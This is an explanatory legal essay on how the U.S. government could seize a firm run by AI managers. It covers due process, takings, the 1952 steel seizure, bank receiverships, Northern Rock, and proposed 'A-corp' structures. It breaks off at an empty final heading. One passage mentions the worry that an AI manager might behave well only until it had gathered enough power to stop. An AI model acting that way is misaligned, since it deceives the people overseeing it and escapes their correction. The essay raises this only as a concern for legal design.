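# Due process, innocent owners and political resistance when a government tries to seize an AI-run firm

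## What an AI-run firm is, and what protects it from seizure

An AI-run firm is a company that has human owners but leaves its business decisions, mostly or wholly, to AI systems. As in any company, the owners hold the shares and collect the profits, but the AI systems set prices, sign contracts and decide where to expand. A government might want to take over such a firm because its AI managers were breaking the law or putting people in danger, or because officials had decided it was too useful to stay in private hands. Seizure means any act by which a state takes control of a firm, its shares or its assets against the owners' will.

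No government has yet seized an AI-run firm. But governments have seized many ordinary companies, or tried to, and the people who stood to lose have fought back in court and in politics. In the United States, owners' main defenses are the constitutional requirements that the government follow a fair procedure when it takes property and pay for private property it takes for public use. How much these requirements would slow the government down depends partly on who owns or backs the company.

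### Companies with no humans in charge

Some legal writing on companies and AI concerns companies run without any humans. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a corporation, partnership or other legal entity in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm, as long as they can no longer modify it. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, argues that people can already set up such entities lawfully, using most of the company forms that most countries offer.

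The argument builds on a method that another law professor, Shawn Bayern, worked out for the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners are called members. A founder sets up two LLCs with identical operating agreements, each of which puts an autonomous system in control. The founder makes each LLC a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company still has the other as a member, so the rules for LLCs that have lost all their members don't apply. Bayern also claimed that an LLC could continue with no members, though the two-company method doesn't depend on this. LoPucki finds that claim questionable, and Matthew Scherer, who writes on AI and law, has argued that a memberless LLC can last only a short time.

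Bayern thought that an AI could not run a corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki disagrees, at least about Delaware, whose statute requires a board unless the corporation's certificate provides otherwise. He tested his reading by filing a certificate for BA 230 Corporation that said it would have no board and an LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter. This is decent evidence that the state will accept such a filing, but it doesn't settle whether the arrangement would survive a lawsuit.

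A government trying to seize an ownerless company would face a mostly practical problem. LoPucki points out that an algorithm can copy itself into new companies in other jurisdictions, and that a court order seizing one copy's assets would not affect the rest. (Delaware offered to form a company within an hour for $1,000.) But no shareholder would lose money or complain to a senator if the seizure succeeded. When an AI-run firm has human owners, officials can find them easily, but the owners can sue and vote.

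Bayern saw few dangers in ownerless companies, arguing that software with one willing human collaborator can already do nearly everything such companies could. LoPucki replies that a human collaborator has scruples and can go to prison. An AI-run firm lets AI systems do most of the business an ownerless company could, but it also involves people, whom the state can threaten but who have rights of their own.

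### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) contains the fullest design for a company with human owners and AI managers. AI agents copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so when one of them causes harm, a court may be unable to tell which one did it, or even how many there were. To address this, the paper proposes the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a legal person that can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they invested but not their personal assets.

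A cryptographic key would give control of the company. The human owner hands the key to an AI manager, and any act that carries the company's digital signature counts as the company's act. The manager can give other AI systems more limited permissions, such as to read the accounts or spend up to $100, and can withdraw them. A bank would check the signature and the permission, and would not need to care which AI system sent the request.

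The A-corp remains a proposal, although Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies whose members govern them through software. Even without the A-corp, an ordinary corporation whose human directors approve whatever the AI systems recommend would fit the definition of an AI-run firm today.

The proposal's designers want the state to be able to seize a company's resources. AI systems need money to act and computing power to run, so a court that can take these away has leverage over the AI system managing the company. Arbel and colleagues also consider the worry that an AI system might behave well only until it had gathered enough power to stop. They reply, in part, that the state could confiscate a misbehaving A-corp's assets and extinguish the company. This would work only if the state could act in time and overcome the owners' opposition. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described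 a future in which too many people depend on AI-run firms for anyone to close them.

The key would also matter in a seizure. If officials took every share in an A-corp without obtaining the key or having it cancelled, they would own a company that the old AI manager still ran.

### Whose rights they are

The AI systems have no constitutional rights of their own that could be used to contest a seizure. LoPucki describes an algorithm as property, which can neither own anything nor bind anyone to a contract. Under the A-corp proposal, an AI system would also have no legal identity outside the company. The protections belong to the company, which the law treats as a person, and to its human owners. The company owns the bank accounts, software and contracts, while the shareholders own the shares, so which of them has the better claim depends on what the state takes.

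AI systems could still direct the company's legal defence. LoPucki argues that an algorithm in control of a company can exercise the company's rights and hire people to appear in court for it. The AI manager of an A-corp could settle the company's lawsuits as it saw fit. A government might therefore face a well-funded defence run by AI systems for a company whose right to a defence nobody disputes.

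Both guarantees are in the Fifth Amendment. The Due Process Clause, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Due Process Clause*, protects any person against loss of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". For property, this usually means notice and a fair hearing before the government acts or soon afterwards, which lawyers call procedural due process. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the fair market value, when it takes private property for public use. The Fourteenth Amendment repeats the due process guarantee against the states. Companies count as persons here, a point that the commentary in Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA* treats as beyond doubt. Pruitt, writing for History.com, notes that the protection applies against both state and federal government.

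Neither clause forbids seizure as such. A government satisfies both if it has legal authority to act, gives the owners a proper hearing and pays them a fair price. If the official who orders the seizure lacks that authority, the seizure can fail before anyone considers hearings or payment.

### Four ways to take a company

Suppose a freight-booking firm matches cargo with trucks, and its AI systems quote prices, pick carriers and handle complaints. It takes in $2 billion a year and makes a profit of $400 million, and investors value it at $10 billion. Its 40,000 shareholders own an average of $250,000 of stock each. It has 3 million customers and 60 employees, or 50,000 customers per employee. Many people would notice if the firm stopped, and its employees could not keep it going by hand.

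The government could force the owners to sell the firm. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Vann, 2023), written for the Congressional Research Service, describes eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent, as older than the Constitution. The example firm would cost around $10 billion, although owners and governments can argue for years about how to value a company.

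In a forfeiture, the government takes property because of its link to an offence and pays no compensation. Suppose the freight firm's AI systems had knowingly booked loads for smugglers. Prosecutors could seek the money from those bookings, and perhaps much more. A federal statute protects innocent owners, meaning those who did not know of the offence or who did what could reasonably be expected to stop it. An owner who leaves every decision to software has an obvious reason to claim not to have known.

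Regulatory takeover is used in industries that the state already supervises closely. An agency replaces the managers with a conservator, who runs the firm, or a receiver, who winds it up. Congress has passed statutes allowing this for banks but not for freight-booking companies, so the government would probably need a new law first, which would give the owners warning.

The remaining method is the emergency order, in which a president cites an urgent danger and tells officials to take possession of the firm, or tells the firm to do as officials say. It is the fastest method, and it depends more than any other on whether the president had the power to give the order.

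### When the hearing has to come

Speed is where an AI-run firm strains the ordinary rules. If the firm can move its money in seconds, advance notice gives it a chance to do so. If the government acts without notice, it may wreck a $10 billion company by mistake. American courts handle this sort of conflict with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case about disability benefits. Officials had stopped a man's Social Security payments without first holding an evidentiary hearing, and he argued that they owed him one. As Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* records, the Supreme Court ruled against him on February 24, 1976, with Justices Brennan and Marshall dissenting. Due process, the majority said, "is flexible", and a court deciding how much of it a person should get must consider:

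1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of adding more procedure;
3. the government's interest, which includes the burden of the extra procedure.

Mistakes about benefits were fairly easy to repair, which helped the government's case. A claimant who won at the later hearing was entitled to full retroactive relief, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. The freight firm's owners could not count on full relief. If officials switched off the AI systems, bookings worth about $5.5 million a day would stop, and customers would find another service within the week. A judge who later returned the company could not bring those customers back. If officials kept the AI systems running under new supervision, the damage might be small. The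 private interest is large in either case, but a later hearing could repair more of the harm if the government carried out the seizure with less disruption.

The risk of error looks high. Nobody can infer an AI system's reasons from its code with much confidence, and officials in a hurry could easily mistake a pricing fault for fraud. It is less clear how much a hearing would help. Owners who leave the decisions to AI systems may know little more than the officials do, and 60 employees cannot have watched every booking. Good records would help, because every act of an A-corp would carry a signature that investigators could trace through the chain of permissions. But such records would also let officials check the facts before a seizure, which weakens the case for hearing the owners first.

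The government would cite the danger of delay in its favor. LoPucki's worry that copies could slip across borders is strongest for companies without owners. It is weaker for the freight firm, because the shareholders, the employees and most of the customers would stay where they are, though the money and the software might not.

The Court gave no formula, and judges do not do sums of this kind, but a rough calculation shows where the argument would settle. Let *p* be the chance that officials seize the firm wrongly without a prior hearing, *q* the chance with one, *L* the loss that a later hearing could not repair, and *D* the harm to be expected while everyone waits. The hearing should come first if

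(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*.

Suppose that a prior hearing would cut the chance of a mistake from 15% to 5%, and that a wrongful seizure would permanently destroy a fifth of the firm's value, or $2 billion. The left side is then $200 million. If officials think there is a 1 in 50 chance of a $20 billion disaster during the wait, *D* is $400 million and they may seize first. If the chance is 1 in 200, *D* is $100 million and the owners get their hearing. These figures are invented, but they show that the answer can depend on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure. A judge with a frightened government on one side and a profitable company on the other would have to rely on someone's estimate.

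A judge would probably look for a compromise, such as a short freeze on transfers of money and software while bookings continued. A hearing would follow a few days later, and control of the firm would not change before then. The freeze would limit the harm from waiting and most of the damage from a mistake. It would work only if the AI managers obeyed it or the banks and computing providers could enforce it without them.

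### Three positions

One view is that the law would block a seizure. Judges would order the government to stop or to return the company, and the government would comply. If that is right, owners in past seizures should have kept their companies or recovered them while there was still something left to recover.

Alternatively, the law might set only the price and timing of a seizure. Courts would make the government hold a hearing, perhaps after the seizure, and pay what it owed, but a government willing to do both would end up with the firm. *Mathews* supports this view, since a court applying it decides when the hearing happens, not whether the state may ultimately take the property. If so, past cases should show owners who lost control early and spent years suing over money.

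The remaining possibility is that the main obstacle to seizure is political rather than legal. Most of the freight firm's 3 million customers have no property in the firm, so they have little standing (the right to bring a case because one's own legal interest is at stake), but they can vote. If their votes are what protects the firm, governments should back away from seizures that the courts would have allowed, and a company with few customers and no political allies should be seized quickly, however good its lawyers are.

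## The steel mills, 1952: a seizure without a statute

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills by emergency order to prevent a strike. The companies sued, won in the Supreme Court, and had their mills back within eight weeks of the seizure. Their case is the strongest American support for the view that the law would block a seizure, but the Court's reasoning would protect the owners of an AI-run firm less than the result suggests.

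### Eight weeks in government hands

When the steelworkers' union and the companies could not agree on a new contract, Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union put off its strike while the board worked. The union accepted the board's recommendations, but the companies rejected them, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. In an address that evening, he said that he owed American troops in the field the weapons they needed to survive (Truman Library, 1952).

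Sawyer had no staff who could make steel. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), he told the president of each company to stay on as operating manager for the United States. The companies went on collecting and spending money in their own names, and Truman's order allowed them to keep paying dividends. But Sawyer could now set the wages and working conditions at issue in the labor dispute.

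The companies obeyed under protest and went to court. Truman reported the seizure to Congress on April 9 and wrote again on April 21, but Congress did nothing. A government lawyer told Judge David Pine that the president had acted on inherent executive power, not on any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Pine rejected this argument. On April 30 he ordered Sawyer to give up the mills by issuing a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds until a case is decided. An appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and 13, and ruled for the companies by six votes to three on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

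The case moved extremely fast for a dispute about presidential power in wartime, but the government still held the mills for a month after a judge had told it to leave. That did limited harm in 1952, because the same managers were making the same steel. Officials who held an AI-run firm for a month could copy its software, retrain it or learn how it set prices, and a court could not undo that by handing back the shares. They would also need someone to carry out their orders. Sawyer could rely on the steel company presidents, who had careers to lose and could go to jail. The human directors of an AI-run firm could be given the same orders, but they might not know how to run the business, and officials might lack the key needed to direct the AI systems that did.

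The government had argued that the companies did not need an injunction, because they could sue for money later. The Court disagreed, because earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation when officials had taken property unlawfully, and because the damage to a going business would be hard or impossible to measure. The owners of the freight-booking firm could make the second argument at least as well, since it would be hard to count the customers a seizure had driven away.

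### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, began with the rule that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them. Its lawyers called the seizure procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act of 1950, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. While debating the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes. It chose mediation, boards of inquiry and temporary injunctions instead.

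Without a statute, the government had to rely on the Constitution, and it cited the president's position as chief executive and commander in chief. Black replied that commanding the armed forces does not include taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He also rejected the argument from executive power, because a president carries out the laws that Congress makes, and Truman had in effect written one. Truman's order gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy and authorized an official to issue rules under it. Black added that even if other presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power as a result.

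Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought that a president's power varied with what Congress had done. Milestone Documents describes his concurring opinion as the most influential of the five. He sorted presidential actions into three groups:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the action bears a heavy burden.
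2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome probably depends more on events than on legal theory.
3. The action goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson judged that Truman had acted against the will of Congress. Truman had followed none of the procedures Congress had already set for plants that ignored compulsory government orders, property that the government needed to condemn, and strikes that endangered the economy.

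The rule is less firm than the vote suggests. Only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority from a statute or the Constitution, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Tom Clark thought that presidents have extensive power in a grave emergency if Congress has laid down no procedure for it. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion. Justice Felix Frankfurter declined to say how he would have viewed a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Counting the three dissenters, who would have let Truman keep the mills, at least six justices either accepted some emergency seizures without a statute or left the question open.

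Strikes were an unusually weak basis for a seizure without a statute, because Congress had been legislating about them for years and had considered seizure as a remedy. If an AI-run firm caused an emergency that no legislator had foreseen, a president could claim to be acting where Congress was silent. The owners would answer that Congress had passed many laws on when the government may take over private plants, and that none of them covered this case. It isn't obvious who would win.

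Owning the mills gave the companies the right to sue, but they won because Truman had seized the mills without authorization from Congress. Black wrote that Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for public use", and no justice in the majority suggested that the owners could have resisted a proper statute. Douglas regarded even a week's seizure as a taking that required payment, and had no doubt that the government could condemn a whole industry to keep industrial peace. But he reasoned that only Congress can authorize a seizure the government will have to pay for, because only Congress can raise money. Jackson did cite the Due Process Clause against Truman, though he used it to show that the government may go only as far as the law does.

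### Seizures that stood

Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized the seizure of factories, transport or communications, always with conditions. Some statutes applied only in wartime or only after an owner had refused to supply the government, and some set a date for returning the plant. President Wilson claimed statutory authority for all eleven of his industrial seizures. Franklin Roosevelt made twelve before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943. Three rested on existing statutes, and six came after Congress had declared war. Frankfurter thought only the remaining three, made between June and December 1941, were comparable to Truman's, and he found them too few to establish a presidential power to seize property without a statute.

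When a seizure had a stronger legal basis, owners tended to go to court over compensation. During the First World War, the government ran one Pennsylvania company's railroads for 26 months. The company did not settle its compensation until July 1921, 16 months after getting them back, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Pittsburgh Ry Co*. In *United States v. New River Collieries Co* (1923), the Court held that a coal producer whose stock the government had requisitioned under a wartime statute could claim the market price, and that judges rather than officials were to decide what was fair.

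The closest match to the steel case is *United States v. Pewee Coal*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1951. On May 1, 1943, Roosevelt ordered the seizure of coal mines to avert a national strike. The government made mine officials agree to act as its agents, and had them fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!" It kept Pewee's mine until October 12. The company sued for its operating losses. It did not challenge Roosevelt's authority in court, even though the seizure began the month before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act.

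Those losses came to $36,128.96. A lower court awarded $2,241.26, about 6% of the total, for the part it traced to government operation. Most of that was extra pay that a federal labor board had ordered. Pewee accepted the figure, but the government appealed to the Supreme Court. All nine justices agreed that the government had really taken the mine, even though its managers had stayed in place. They split five to four in favor of paying. Black, writing for four of the five, reasoned that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor, entitled to the profits and liable for the losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the government should pay for losses its own actions had caused. The decision came seven and a half years after Pewee got its mine back.

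Compensation of this kind would not deter a government much. For a temporary seizure, it is ordinarily the reasonable value of using the business. The freight firm earns $400 million a year. If a court set compensation at the profit the owners would have made, taking the firm for 55 days, as long as Truman held the mills, would cost the government about $60 million, or 0.6% of the $10 billion needed to buy it. The government would owe more if its officials ran the firm badly, and on Black's view it would bear the operating losses even if the AI systems caused them. But the owners would have to prove the amount, which could take years.

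### What a president could cite today

The obvious candidate is still the Defense Production Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. President Trump invoked part of it for oil projects on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and several lawyers responded by explaining what the Act allows.

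*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gives the most detailed account of the Defense Production Act's main compulsory powers. They let a president do three things. He can put defense orders at the front of a company's queue, which the government does regularly. He can require a company to accept a contract. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Presidents have barely used this last power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

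Under these powers, the government could make the freight firm carry military cargo ahead of everyone else's and perhaps reserve a share of its bookings for the army. The owners would keep their shares, their profits and their AI managers. An order to replace the AI managers would be much harder to defend. Rozenshtein argues that a demand becomes more vulnerable the further it moves from priority access to something the company already sells, and the government's rules normally let a company reject an order for a service it does not supply. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, similarly said in the Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.

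Under Truman, the Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) says the current law does not typically permit the government to seize companies.

Clark pointed to another statute that Truman had ignored. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president order goods for the armed forces and take immediate possession of a plant whose owner refused or failed to deliver them. To use this power against an AI company, a president would have to show that it was still in force and covered software, and the freight firm makes no goods. Even if the government took the firm's servers this way, it would have no obvious claim to the shares, because possessing a plant is not the same as owning the company.

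These laws help a government get more of what a company makes. A government may be able to stop a company without seizing anything. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes another article by Rozenshtein. Even if the owners of an AI-run firm defeated a seizure, a similar order might leave them with nothing to sell.

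### If Congress acts, or the owners agree

A new statute would remove the objection that defeated Truman. Congress could set the conditions, provide the money and authorize the president to take the shares of a specified kind of company. The president would then have the full congressional support that Jackson described, and the owners could contest only the hearing and the price. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, reaches much the same conclusion. Shareholders could cite the steel case against a president who acted alone, and could argue that the emergency was not serious enough. If a court found that the government had properly authorized the seizure, the seizure would probably go ahead, with compensation close to the market value of the shares.

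The major questions doctrine now gives courts another reason to insist on a clear statute, because it makes judges skeptical when officials claim vast powers on the basis of ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. A president who stretched an old procurement law to cover the takeover of a $10 billion company would risk the same outcome. Even Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (2026), which advocates seizure, acknowledges that the steel ruling restricts what a president can do under the Defense Production Act.

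Passing a new law takes time and would give the firm's owners and customers a chance to lobby against it. In 1952 Congress ignored two messages from the president, even though he had troops in combat. But Jackson observed that legislators can also grant emergency powers in advance and leave them dormant until a president declares that he needs them. The attorney general listed 99 such grants in 1939. If Congress passed one for dangerous AI systems after an accident, the owners of a profitable firm might not notice until a president used it years later, when it would be too late to lobby against it.

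A government can also avoid a legal challenge like the steel companies' by getting the owners to agree. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (2025) contrasts Truman, who took the mills against their owners' wishes, with the Trump administration, which had been acquiring shares in companies that formally consented. Some may have consented under duress, but a company that has just signed a deal with the government is unlikely to sue over it. Rozenshtein argues that a company resisting a Defense Production Act order would probably comply under protest and seek emergency relief in court, much as the steel companies did, but that the government does not have to win that case if the threat alone gets the company to agree.

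By November 2026 the federal government owned stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control. The Pentagon never stated a legal basis for the stakes it took in its suppliers, and *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the likely justifications fail. If no owner is willing to sue, the courts may never decide whether that argument is right.

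## Failing banks: seizure first, hearing afterwards

Truman lost because Congress had not authorized him to take the mills, whereas legislators have authorized officials in advance to take over banks. Regulators can close a bank within a day, often without warning its owners, who rarely get any money. A government worried about an AI-run firm might well want to copy this method, but the courts accepted it for reasons closely tied to banking, and few of them apply to the freight-booking firm.

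### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, in Santa Clara, California, had about $209 billion in assets and $175.4 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulator Closes Silicon Valley Bank and Appoints FDIC Receiver*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and takes charge of failed banks, covered each customer only up to $250,000. The bank relied unusually heavily on deposits above that limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

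Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that in March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. That was almost a quarter of its year-end deposits. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* reports that the run took hours, while the bank runs of 2008 took days.

On Friday, March 10, California's bank regulator took possession of the bank, citing inadequate liquidity and solvency, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC immediately moved the insured deposits to a new bank and promised customers access by Monday morning (FDIC, 2023). On Sunday, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved an exception for risks to the whole financial system, which let the FDIC protect the uninsured deposits too. The FDIC then transferred all the deposits and nearly all the assets to a "bridge bank"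 that it would run while looking for a buyer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The 2023 Banking Contagion*. The bridge bank opened on Monday with normal hours and online banking (S&P Global, 2023), and even uninsured depositors could use all their money again.

Officials removed the senior managers and announced that they would not protect shareholders or certain unsecured lenders, according to the joint statement quoted in the National Law Review. Many ordinary staff must have kept working, since the bank could not otherwise have resumed normal business on Monday.

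### Why the hearing can wait

The leading case began on May 20, 1946, when federal officials appointed a conservator for the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice or a hearing. They accused its managers of running it unlawfully and unsafely. Shareholders sued a week later, according to the Ninth Circuit (1952). A three-judge panel put the old managers back in charge and permanently barred the agency from holding its own hearing on the charges.

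The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Jackson called seizure before a hearing "a drastic procedure" but allowed it. Savings institutions depend on their customers' confidence, and Jackson thought that confidence could not survive an investigation. For that reason, regulators had almost always seized institutions before a hearing, and "in the light of the history and customs of banking" he could not call the practice unconstitutional. The association had 14 days after the seizure to demand a hearing.

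Jackson also pointed out that the association, on whose behalf the shareholders were suing, had obtained a federal charter that made it subject to the statute they were attacking. He reasoned that the association could not keep the charter's benefits while asking a court to strike down one of its main conditions.

The Court did not decide whether the charges against the managers were true, or what owners could do if officials maliciously destroyed a bank's credit. The dispute was still before an appeals court in 1952, six years after the seizure.

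Events at a New York bank in 1985 support Jackson's point about confidence. According to the Federal Circuit's *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, inspected Golden Pacific National Bank without warning after a tip. Rumors of the inspection set off a run before he could issue the order he was preparing, and he closed the bank. The episode also shows why owners distrust the procedure, because the Comptroller's own investigation had started the run, although he also had doubts about the bank's assets.

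In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court looked more closely at how long a hearing can be delayed. A grand jury had indicted the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the FDIC. Six weeks later, the FDIC suspended him without first giving him a hearing. The statute allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision.

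The Court unanimously upheld the statute. It reasoned that the government may postpone a hearing in limited cases if it has an important reason to act promptly and "substantial assurance" that its action is not baseless. The indictment supplied that assurance, because an independent body had found probable cause to think the president had committed a crime. How long the government may delay the hearing depends on much the same factors as in *Mathews*.

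*Mallen* was about suspending one officer, and a bank has other people who can run it. Suspending the freight firm's AI manager would leave 60 employees to serve 3 million customers. That could do as much damage as a seizure, so the owners could argue for a much faster hearing than the bank president got. They could also ask whether anyone other than the officials who wanted the firm had examined the evidence.

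For national banks, Congress has written the rule into a statute. The U.S. Code's *12 USC 191* allows the Comptroller to appoint a receiver "without prior notice or hearings", and the bank then has 30 days to sue. (Silicon Valley Bank had a state charter, so this was not the law that California's regulator used.)

### A judge with 24 hours

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created a way to seize financial companies that fall outside the ordinary bank rules, such as the holding companies that own banks. It is in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Unlike the savings association in *Fahey*, the company gets a hearing before the seizure, but a very short one. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out the steps:

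1. At least two thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two thirds of the FDIC's directors recommend a seizure. (The voting rules differ for brokers and insurers.)
2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, makes seven findings. Among them are that the company is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm the country's financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
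3. The Secretary notifies the company. If its board consents, the FDIC becomes receiver without a judge's approval.
4. If the board refuses, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.
5. The judge holds a confidential hearing at which the company can object.
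6. If the Secretary's case passes the legal test, the judge authorizes the seizure immediately. If it fails, the judge explains why, and the Secretary can correct the petition and file it again.
7. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the Secretary wins automatically and the liquidation begins.

The legal test favors the government. The judge considers whether the Secretary's decision was "arbitrary and capricious" (roughly, without a reasonable basis), not whether it was correct. The judge also reviews only two of the seven findings: that the company is a financial company, and that it is in default or in danger of default. An owner who could prove that a private buyer was ready to rescue the company could not use that proof at the hearing.

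The company can appeal within 30 days, but no court may suspend the seizure in the meantime. In the steel case, Judge Pine ordered the government out of the mills three weeks after Truman seized them. Under Title II, the FDIC could have been selling the company's assets for 20 days by then. Shareholders have no part in the hearing, and because the petition is secret, most would learn of it only after losing control.

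The automatic approval matters most in hard cases, because a judge who needs a week to understand a company will have approved its liquidation by default on the first day.

### Why the owners usually get nothing

The owner of Saratoga Savings and Loan, in California, lost its takings claim against the government in the Federal Circuit's *California Housing Securities Inc v. United States* (1992). Federal regulators had taken possession of Saratoga in November 1989 and disposed of most of its assets the following June. The owner argued that this was a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment, and a permanent government takeover does look like one.

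The judges reasoned that an owner normally has a right to keep others, including the government, off its property, but that Saratoga had never fully had that right. It had entered a business in which regulators could take possession of a firm if unlawful or unsafe practices wasted the firm's assets, and it had accepted that power in exchange for federal deposit insurance. California required the insurance, but the judges answered that nobody had forced Saratoga into the savings business.

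They then had to explain why Pewee Coal had received compensation for the wartime seizure of its mine. They thought Pewee could expect either to be left alone or to be paid, because the government's power to seize the mine had appeared suddenly, after Pewee had chosen to produce coal. Saratoga, by contrast, knew about the regulators' power when it opened.

Two years later the Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to Golden Pacific, whose owners insisted that their bank had been solvent. The bank had been issuing certificates of deposit that it treated as investments for its customers and kept off its books. The Comptroller counted them as debts and was not satisfied that the bank had the assets to cover them. The owners argued that even if regulators had the right to enter the building, the closure had destroyed the value of their shares. Almost nine years after the closure, the judges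 ruled that bank investors could not reasonably have expected the government not to enforce the banking laws.

Owners kept their claim to any surplus despite these decisions. The law in Saratoga's case required a receiver to give shareholders any money left after paying all claims and expenses. A solvent company could leave them much more than a failed bank, which may leave nothing.

Britain also paid shareholders nothing, but it used a different method. Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, lost about a fifth of its retail deposits in a run in September 2007, and the Bank of England kept it operating with loans that reached £27 billion by the end of the year. The government took all the shares on February 22, 2008, the day after Parliament passed the law allowing it to. Investors had valued the company at about £379 million, or 90 pence a share, according to the European Court of Human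 Rights' *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012).

Parliament promised the shareholders compensation but required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support and would offer no more. A Treasury order also required him to treat the bank as unable to continue in business and already in administration, a British insolvency procedure. On those assumptions, he valued the shares at zero. More than 440 former shareholders challenged the figure, but the Upper Tribunal upheld it in *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011).

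The shareholders had a reasonable complaint. The bank's balance sheet showed more assets than debts, and they argued that the government expected to get its loans back with interest and then sell the bank at a profit. They compared the state to someone who deserves a reward for rescuing perishable property, but not the property itself. The European court rejected the claim. In a passage quoted in City A.M.'s *Northern Rock shareholders lose legal fight*, it reasoned that paying for value that only state support had preserved would encourage other banks to rely on similar help. *Right to Property and Bank Nationalizations* criticizes the court for deferring completely to the state and for treating individual investors the same as corporate ones.

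Northern Rock had about 150,000 small shareholders, some of whom had received their shares as customers or employees. They were a sympathetic group, though two investment funds that held almost a fifth of the ordinary shares had bought them after the rescue began. Their numbers and the sympathetic case did not win the small shareholders compensation. Dennis Grainger, who led their lawsuit, was still campaigning more than nine years after the seizure, as he wrote in *Dennis Grainger update on Northern Rock Small Shareholder Compensation Fight* (2017). If the Northern Rock campaign is any guide, the freight firm's 40,000 shareholders would need allies to win compensation.

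### What the freight firm lacks

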